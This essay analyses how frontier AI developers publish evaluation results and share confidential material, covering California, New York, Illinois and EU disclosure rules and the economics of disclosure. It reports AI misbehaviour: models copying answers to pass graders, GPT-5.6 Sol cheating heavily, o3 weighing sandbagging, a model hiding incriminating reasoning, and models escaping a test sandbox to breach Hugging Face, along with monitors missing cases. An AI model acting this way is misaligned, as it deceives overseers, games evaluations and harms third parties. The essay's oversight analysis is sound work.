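# Publishing Frontier AI Evaluation Results and Developers' Willingness to Share Confidential Information

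## What is published about frontier AI tests, and what stays confidential?

An AI evaluation tests or investigates what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They publish part of what they learn, mainly in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. Most of the material behind those results stays inside the company, but developers share some of it through confidential access, in which outsiders agree to keep part of what they learn private. People who work on AI oversight disagree about how this confidential sharing changes when a law or contract requires developers to publish more.

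### Who runs the tests

The developer's own staff usually test first. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes two stages of this internal testing. Staff first assess whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, they assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outside assessors may check this work, try different methods of their own, or supply expertise the company lacks. According to the Forum, they complement the internal process but don't replace it, and they should receive only the information necessary.

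Some of these outsiders are third-party evaluators, organisations independent of both the developer and the government, such as METR and Apollo Research. Others are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most outside testing has been done through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model and reading its responses. The findings may appear in the evaluator's own report, the developer's system card, or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, has sections of about a page each on the findings of UK AISI and Apollo.

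### One result, from transcript to system card

An invented example shows what is left out of published test results. A developer gives a new model 100 programming tasks. In one of them, the model must repair a slow program, and a hidden checker compares its output with the right answer. Two hours into a three-hour run, the model comes across the file with the checker's answer. It writes that copying the answer would be quicker than fixing the program, and copies it. The transcript records the instructions, each command and its result, the reasoning the model writes as it works, and the final submission.

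The grader marks the task as a pass, one of 60. This result records only pass or fail and omits the history of the run, so the copied answer looks like the honest ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a tool for recovering the missing information.

The tool in that 2026 paper traces each value in the answer to its source, which requires the transcript and not just the score. The source may be the output of a command the model ran, something the model read, or text the model entered directly.

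Scores can also be too low. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the transcripts of 13 models on a customer-service test and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including wrong database entries and ambiguous instructions. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the models on average completed 40.0% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 20.8%.

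In the invented example, a reviewer at the developer reads the transcripts and finds that the model copied the answer in eight of its 60 passes. The internal report therefore gives two pass rates, 60% with the copied passes and 52% without them. It also includes two facts that no single transcript contains: an earlier version of the model copied only once, and the company's automatic monitor caught three of the eight cases. Managers who read the report don't see the runs themselves, so they depend on the reviewer's judgement of what counts as copying.

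A third-party evaluator then gets two weeks with the finished model and a summary of the internal report. In its own report, the evaluator warns that the model sometimes copies answers, and describes one case. The developer asks for a redaction, the removal of specified information before wider release, because the monitor's failures would show an attacker what the monitor misses, and the evaluator agrees. The evaluator never saw the earlier version, so its report doesn't cover whether the copying increased during training.

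The system card accurately reports that the model completes 52% of the tasks, compared with 47% for its predecessor, and that external testers observed occasional shortcuts. It does not disclose that the 52% figure depends on a judgement about eight runs, or that the monitor missed five of them.

METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its family, depended heavily on how cheating was scored. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) with the cheating runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR published all three figures and regarded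 none as a robust measurement. Had it published only the first, as its standard method would suggest, readers would have had no sign of the problem.

System cards are often long, and precise in parts. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break the company's harassment policy, and explains how OpenAI replayed old conversations to get the estimate. But published results usually lack the information needed to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a survey of the public record, found that nearly all results lacked the inputs needed to rerun the test, and that the gap was widest in developers' reports on their own models.

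### What the confidential material can show

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, and gives an idea of the material behind the public document. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its internal monitoring, and the questions from a staff survey on model use, with details of the follow-up. METR already had, from earlier work, a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits.

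**Model checkpoints** are copies of a model saved at different points in training. A bad habit can appear partway through training and later become hard to detect without going away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a stretch of training in which OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning that it was being tested 2% of the time to over 20%. A test of the finished model shows only the final rate, which can be hard to interpret. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than its predecessor did. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may still recognise them but no longer mention it. Earlier checkpoints could help show which explanation is right.

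Developers have reasons to hold back model versions without safety training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious tester could use one to help with a cyberattack. Deeper technical access, such as to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, can also let outsiders work out parts of its design.

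A model's written reasoning can show intent that its final answer does not. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which o3 considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its score was unaffected. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Developers restrict access to reasoning records partly because rivals could train their own models to imitate the reasoning. Test transcripts may also contain dangerous biological details or reveal weaknesses in safeguards.

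**Training data** records can show an evaluator what dangerous knowledge to look for, how much hazardous material got past the filters, and whether the test questions were in the training set. If they were, a high score may reflect memorization. The GPT-5.6 card covers data in one general paragraph, which names broad sources such as the public internet and describes filtering. A detailed account would reveal the company's valuable methods for selecting and cleaning data to competitors.

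**Deployment logs** record what a model did in use, including within the developer's own company. They make it possible to check reassuring totals, because even a small gap in monitoring can include the most important activity. OpenAI has reported that its internal monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. But in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the monitors that read model reasoning were not running on those tests. Logs also contain users' private conversations and company secrets, and an attacker could use them to find where monitoring is weak.

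**Incident records** show who looked at an alarm, how fast, and whether anyone fixed the cause. They also have gaps. When METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Developers worry that sharing incident records will embarrass them, and that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a document more easily once an outsider has it.

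**Staff interviews** reveal undocumented information, such as how a safety procedure works when staff are busy or which safeguards their own builders distrust. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell a visitor about concerns they have not raised with management. Such disclosures are much of an interview's value to an evaluator, but interviews also give the developer less control over what gets out, including secrets unrelated to safety.

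Each outside organisation that holds confidential material is another place it can leak from. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a rule that only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's outputs. Staff learn not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because that would narrow down which ones they have. METR (2026) also reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data.

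### Three audiences and three decisions

Disputes about transparency are easier to follow when it is clear who would receive the information. The public includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, but also competitors and attackers, and nobody can take back information once it is published. A regulator can receive material in confidence and may have legal power to act on it. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state. An evaluator may see more of the raw evidence than the public or a regulator, but usually only on terms the developer has accepted.

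Different readers also need different details. In the invented case, a member of the public needs to know how far to trust the 52%, a regulator needs to know that the monitor missed five cases out of eight, and the evaluator needs the transcripts. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends different levels of detail for the public and for trusted bodies such as governments. It adds the developer as an audience, since the company needs the full account of a weakness to fix it.

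The developer, for its part, faces three decisions:

- **Whether to test.** This includes whether to keep records and whether anyone reads them. If nobody at the invented company had opened the transcripts, the score would have stayed at 60% and there would have been nothing awkward to disclose.
- **Whether to share.** A company can run a thorough test and show the evaluator only a summary, or only the finished model.
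- **Whether to publish.** A company can show an evaluator everything and still keep the findings from the public. Contracts for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, may move some of this power to the evaluator.

A publication rule directly affects the decision to publish, but a company that expects the rule can respond by testing less or sharing less. When a company does this because it fears disclosure, the result is called a chilling effect.

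### The two opposed claims

Some argue that demanding fuller public reports may leave evaluators with less to report, because publication makes developers guarded. An evaluator with deep access is more likely to find something the company would not want published, such as a monitor that failed after the company had vouched for it. While access is voluntary, a developer that grants it takes on legal and reputational risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could reduce both the number of developers willing to take part and the depth of access they allow.

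The opposing argument is that publication makes developers accountable. If findings stay private, the company faces no public pressure to fix the problems found, and outsiders cannot judge the evaluation's quality. Announcing only that an evaluation took place may even mislead people into thinking it found no problems. Kirgis and colleagues make a related complaint that developers ask the public to trust test results without evidence when they release models. Publication may also benefit developers, since credible outside scrutiny can improve their reputation.

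Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing results can push developers to fix problems and that it can make them less willing to share information with evaluators. They still recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights to redact. Both claims can be true, because the first is about how a developer responds to findings and the second is about what it lets outsiders see. They conflict when a rule that increases the pressure to fix problems also gives the company a reason to keep evaluators from finding them.

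## What must developers publish, and what may they report in confidence?

Three US states and the European Union have written rules on what frontier developers must disclose about the dangers of their models. None requires developers to publish their raw test results. Developers publish summaries and report some of the more sensitive material to a government office in confidence.

Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, is in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

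### California's law and New York's version of it

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

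Much of a typical system card is unrelated to these dangers, so SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish that material. In the invented case from the previous section, the developer could leave out the programming score unless it had used that test to assess a catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it includes this information.

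Developers report other information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests because, according to the legislature, publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

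The public can therefore read how a company plans to manage the risks of internal use, but not what the company found. This is a large omission because the models a company uses internally will most often be more capable than its public ones, and may run with fewer safeguards (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

New York first passed a more demanding law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 would have required developers to document and keep detailed test results and to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier text with one close to California's and removed both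 requirements.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" its risks, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 provides for sharing incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

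### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

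The developer must give the auditor confidential access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the law. This requirement covers only an auditor whom the developer selects and pays. The developer can limit note-taking, forbid copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The audit report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls. It must also describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which gives outsiders some idea of the audit's depth. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

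State officials therefore see less than the auditor does. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from records requests, but it doesn't require developers to hand one over. It also doesn't require the auditor to tell the public whether the redactions removed anything important. The audit covers only the part of the act on frameworks and publication, so the auditor doesn't have to check incident reporting, which comes under a separate part.

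### The European rules

The EU gives its regulator much more than the states give theirs. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign.

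A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists the report's contents: the risks the company identified, its analysis of them, and its safeguards. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the company to submit the report without redactions, unless national security law demands them. The report must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. None of the three state laws requires companies to give officials samples of test inputs and outputs.

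The public may get less information under the Code than it does in California. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

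The Code also requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip this step if the model meets the same "similarly safe or safer" standard, or if the company searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must explain why.

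After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes the models' written reasoning where it exists. Developers often hold back both, so these terms go well beyond what an evaluator could demand under the state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
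|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Public receives** | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
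| **Only the authority receives** | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | As in California | As in California | Full Model Report; incident reports |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | As in California | Protection of safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
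| **Public explanation of redactions** | Required, as far as secrecy allows | As in California | As in California | Not required |
| **Who holds the full text** | Developer, for five years | Developer, for five years | Developer, for five years; auditor may see it | Developer and AI Office |
| **Duty to test** | Only what the developer's framework promises | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit | Yes |
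| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation in New York or Illinois. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them, though smaller ones must also report incidents.

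### Who has to run a test?

No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to test a model. The framework must describe the company's approach to assessing dangerous capabilities, and the transparency report must summarise the assessments the company carried out under that framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures; developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

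SB 53 can still create a duty to test indirectly, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose one company promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every major release, and another promises to test "where appropriate". If both skip the test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

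The duty to report on internal use has a similar weakness. It applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements for the assessments rewards companies for skipping them or doing them less rigorously. They propose setting those requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company is worse off for having looked for problems.

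New York has the same gap, and the Illinois audit only partly closes it. An auditor can catch a company that promised a test and didn't run it, or that described the results misleadingly. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, not to examine the model, so a company with a vague framework could pass. Only the EU rules require an evaluation regardless of what the company has promised.

The states' restraint has some merit. Test methods change quickly, and a test that a legislature wrote into law in 2025 could be useless by now. Even the scoring is unsettled. METR produced three very different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU handles this by putting the duty to evaluate in the Act and leaving most of the method to the Code, which is easier to revise. A state could do much the same by letting an agency set minimum requirements.

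### Could trade secrets empty the reports?

All three state laws let developers redact whatever is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer makes the first judgement of what is necessary. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

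Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argued that the exception for trade secrets could stop these laws from working. The article examined draft bills in four states, including the three that now have laws. Its argument starts from how easily information qualifies as a trade secret. The company must keep the information secret, and the secrecy must make it commercially valuable. Trade secrets can include training data, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

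Methods for testing safety can qualify too. Hattingh imagines a new, very efficient test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could legally redact the whole procedure, leaving readers no way to judge whether the test was any good.

A company might also redact information because it is embarrassing, and justify the redaction by saying the information is arguably a trade secret. Courts usually settle such claims only when somebody contests them, and the bills had no procedure for challenging them. Hattingh doubted that auditors would make up for this, since the developer chooses them and they may have neither the interest nor the expertise to rule on trade secrets.

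Hattingh noted that the New York and Illinois bills would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety protocol. The enacted laws do not give the attorney general that right. An attorney general might still obtain the text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. That possibility is presumably one reason the laws make developers keep the unredacted text.

Hattingh does not want to abolish the exception, and there are good reasons to keep one. AI companies spend heavily on methods that a rival could copy at once from a published document. US law also treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A law that forces a company to reveal a trade secret without compensation might therefore be unconstitutional.

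Such a case is likely to depend on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it made its investment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Publishing data that Monsanto submitted later, when the law no longer promised secrecy, was not a taking. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could expect it because the law had traditionally allowed it.

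Hattingh concludes that states should limit the exception early, because generous treatment now could give AI companies a similar expectation later. This risk seems real but manageable, since the Monsanto decision suggests that a state can change the terms for future information if it gives clear notice. Information from before the change may stay protected.

The proposed limit would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer would have to submit its redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. According to Hattingh, US rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials contest secrecy claims in this way.

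These changes would help with redactions, but omissions are a larger gap in the laws. The laws require summaries, and a developer can leave a fact out of a summary without redacting anything. In the invented case, the system card never mentioned that the monitor had missed five of eight cases. Even if the state laws had covered that test, the developer would not have had to explain the omission, because the duty to explain applies only to redactions. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover the worst omissions, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the developer had instead included the monitor's failures and then redacted them, it could have justified the redaction on cybersecurity grounds, which Hattingh's proposal would keep.

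The trade-secrets critique is right that nobody outside the company has a clear duty to check redactions. But it probably overstates how much developers need the exception, since a company that wants to reveal little can write a short summary.

### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of the incident rules. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its part in it five days later.

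SB 53 was the only state law in force, and it arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

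The fourth kind needs no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena take these conditions one at a time:

- **Deception.** The models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
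- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment, and did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident was far from the scale of harm in the law's definition.

A developer often can't tell whether such conditions hold until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once the developer knows they hold, even though reporting is meant to produce that knowledge. They would require a report when an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The break-in meets all three criteria.

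Even if the duty did apply, SB 53 would have required only a confidential report giving the date of the event, the reasons it qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Much of what the public later learned came from OpenAI's own account and from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, neither of which SB 53 required.

Some other duties under SB 53 did apply. OpenAI had to follow any commitments in its published framework about identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and it could not make materially misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. If, after the break-in, it assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use, it had to summarize that assessment in its next confidential report to the state. It did not need a transparency report for the unreleased model, because SB 53 does not count giving others access for evaluation as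 deployment, and internal testing is even further from deployment.

The EU's incident rules fit the event better. A company that follows the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI has signed the Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been released. It is less clear how the duty applies to a breach during internal testing that also involved a model not yet on the market. The Commission could not have enforced the duty in July, because its power to do so began on August 2.

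The New York and Illinois laws will not close the gap when they take effect in January, because they define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Their 72-hour deadline only speeds up reports of incidents that meet that definition. New York's new office may consider requiring further reports, including information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks this general power because SB 53 lets it write rules only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of the state's own.

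## Why might publication make a developer share less, and when might it make one share more?

California, New York and Illinois leave frontier developers largely free to decide which tests to run and which third-party evaluators to let in. So what outsiders learn depends partly on what developers expect to gain or lose by looking for problems and revealing them. Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar choice, how much a seller tells buyers when it can find out more about its product than they can. They have shown how a duty to publish can discourage testing, and why silence can hurt a company as much as bad news.

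### What a developer stands to lose and gain

Publication can do harm whether the findings are good or bad. A report that explains how a developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data reveals trade secrets even if the filter worked perfectly. Publishing a prompt that gets past a safeguard helps attackers even if the company handled the discovery responsibly.

Other risks to the company arise only when the findings are bad. Its reputation may suffer if customers lose confidence or journalists write about the failure. In a later lawsuit, a written finding that a monitor missed most cases could help show that the company knew of the problem and so increase its liability. A regulator may fine the company or demand changes. The legal and regulatory risks don't depend on publication, since a court may obtain an unpublished report and a regulator can act on one it received in confidence.

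A developer can often redact secret methods and attack details without hiding how safe the model is, but to protect its reputation it would have to redact the finding that readers need. Sometimes the same information is both embarrassing to the developer and useful to an attacker, as the monitor's failures were in the invented case from the first section.

The gains from sharing also differ in whether they require publication. An evaluator who finds a flaw early gives the developer time to fix it before users or attackers find it, even if nothing is published. But a developer needs published results to make its safety claims credible. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to say and almost impossible to check. A developer's claim that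 its model is safe has the same weakness until someone independent publishes evidence. That evidence may also win the trust of cautious customers such as banks and hospitals.

Confidential access provides early warning with fairly little downside, but it brings little public credibility. A developer with good results may want its evaluator to publish more than planned.

### Why silence can look like bad news

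Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but may say nothing or something vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller leaves the box unlabeled, the buyer assumes it is empty. The seller's best choice is therefore to state the true number.

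The same reasoning works when there are many sellers. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, and the next group has a reason to reveal its grades. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

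Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". If this described frontier AI, a law against lying would be enough to get developers to publish their results. The developer with the safest model would publish first, the next safest would follow, and customers would assume the worst of any company that didn't.

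Developers publish a good deal without being forced to, which partly supports the unravelling argument, but they also leave a lot out and keep their customers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions that unravelling needs, including that quality lies on a single scale, sellers know their own quality, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. All four are doubtful for AI evaluation. Economists have worked out most fully what happens when disclosure is costly and when buyers don't know whether the seller has anything to disclose.

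### When publishing is costly

Smith's lecture sets out a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Verrecchia, which adds a fixed cost of disclosure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reliable safety test scores every AI model from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and the market values a model at its score. Publishing costs the developer 20 in lost trade secrets.

Developers with scores above 40 now publish, and the rest stay silent. The silent developers' scores average 20, so the market pays 20 for a model without a published score. A developer with a score of exactly 40 gets 20 either way, since publishing brings in 40 and costs 20. In general, the cut-off is the score at which a model's value minus the cost of publishing equals the average value of the models below it. With evenly spread scores, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 30 the cut-off is 60, and at a cost of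 50 or more nobody publishes.

Buyers know what to infer when a developer withholds a score, so their estimates are right on average. However, they can't tell a model that scored 5 from one that scored 35. This may be tolerable for ordinary products, but a regulator worried about catastrophic risk needs to know which model scored 5.

The cut-off can also move down. If redaction reduces the cost of publishing from 20 to 10, developers with scores between 20 and 40 start to publish. Better measurement also lowers the cut-off. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Many AI evaluations are far from precise, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a developer would have a respectable excuse for withholding an imprecise result.

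How much publication harms a developer depends on how competitors would react. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, such as a cost advantage they can't copy, from good news that shows them an opportunity. Firms have strong reason to reveal the first kind and some reason to hide the second. A developer that reports a low rate of harmful answers, without the method behind it, gives competitors little they can use, but one that reports a sudden jump in ability from a new kind of training shows them which research to pursue.

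### When outsiders can't tell whether evidence exists

A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would be harmless to reveal apart from its effect on the share price. One answer, which Smith works through in a lecture, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

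Suppose scores again run from 0 to 100 and publishing has no cost, but half the developers never ran the test. Their models are worth 50 on average. A developer with a bad score can hide among them by not publishing, and it does better that way if its score is below about 41. If only one developer in ten hasn't run the test, hiding is harder, and the cut-off falls to about 24.

One way to get developers to publish more is to disclose which tests took place, even without the results. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice do a little of this for outside evaluations, but neither gives the public a full list of internal tests. A developer that ran twelve tests and describes four can therefore omit the other eight with little risk that the public will notice.

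Readers' limited time also helps developers withhold unfavourable results. In Milgrom's second version of the sales encounter, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's facts, so the seller presents the most favourable ones. A skeptical buyer can allow for this only if they know roughly how many facts the seller had to choose from, and a customer with an hour to spend on a long system card rarely does.

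Many people don't draw the skeptical conclusion. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospital patients keep believing their own doctors are above average when nobody publishes ratings. They also describe how all cigarette makers, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm because the subject put people off smoking. For the same reason, a developer with an unusually honest model might hesitate to publish the model's rate of deception if customers would take the figure as evidence about AI in general.

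### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The arguments so far treat the developer's knowledge as fixed, but a developer chooses whether to test, and a publication duty can affect that choice. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a conclusion they called paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

In a simple example, an AI model is worth 100 to customers if it is sound and 20 if it has a serious flaw. Everyone knows it has a 0.7 chance of being sound, so customers will pay 76 for an untested model (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20). A test is free and always gives the right answer.

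Suppose first that the law requires developers to publish the result of any test they run, and the state can enforce this. If a developer has published no result, customers know it hasn't tested and pay 76. If it does test, it gets 100 with a chance of 0.7 and 20 with a chance of 0.3, which also averages 76. Testing gains the developer nothing on average, so it won't test if the test costs even a little or if it dislikes risk.

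Without a duty to publish, a developer could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. If customers still paid 76 when it published nothing, it would earn 92.8 on average (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 76). But customers can work this out, so they stop believing that a silent developer hasn't tested. They treat silence as a sign of a flaw and pay only 20, even if the developer hasn't tested. Every developer then tests and publishes. With a duty to publish, a developer can safely skip testing because customers trust that silence means it hasn't tested.

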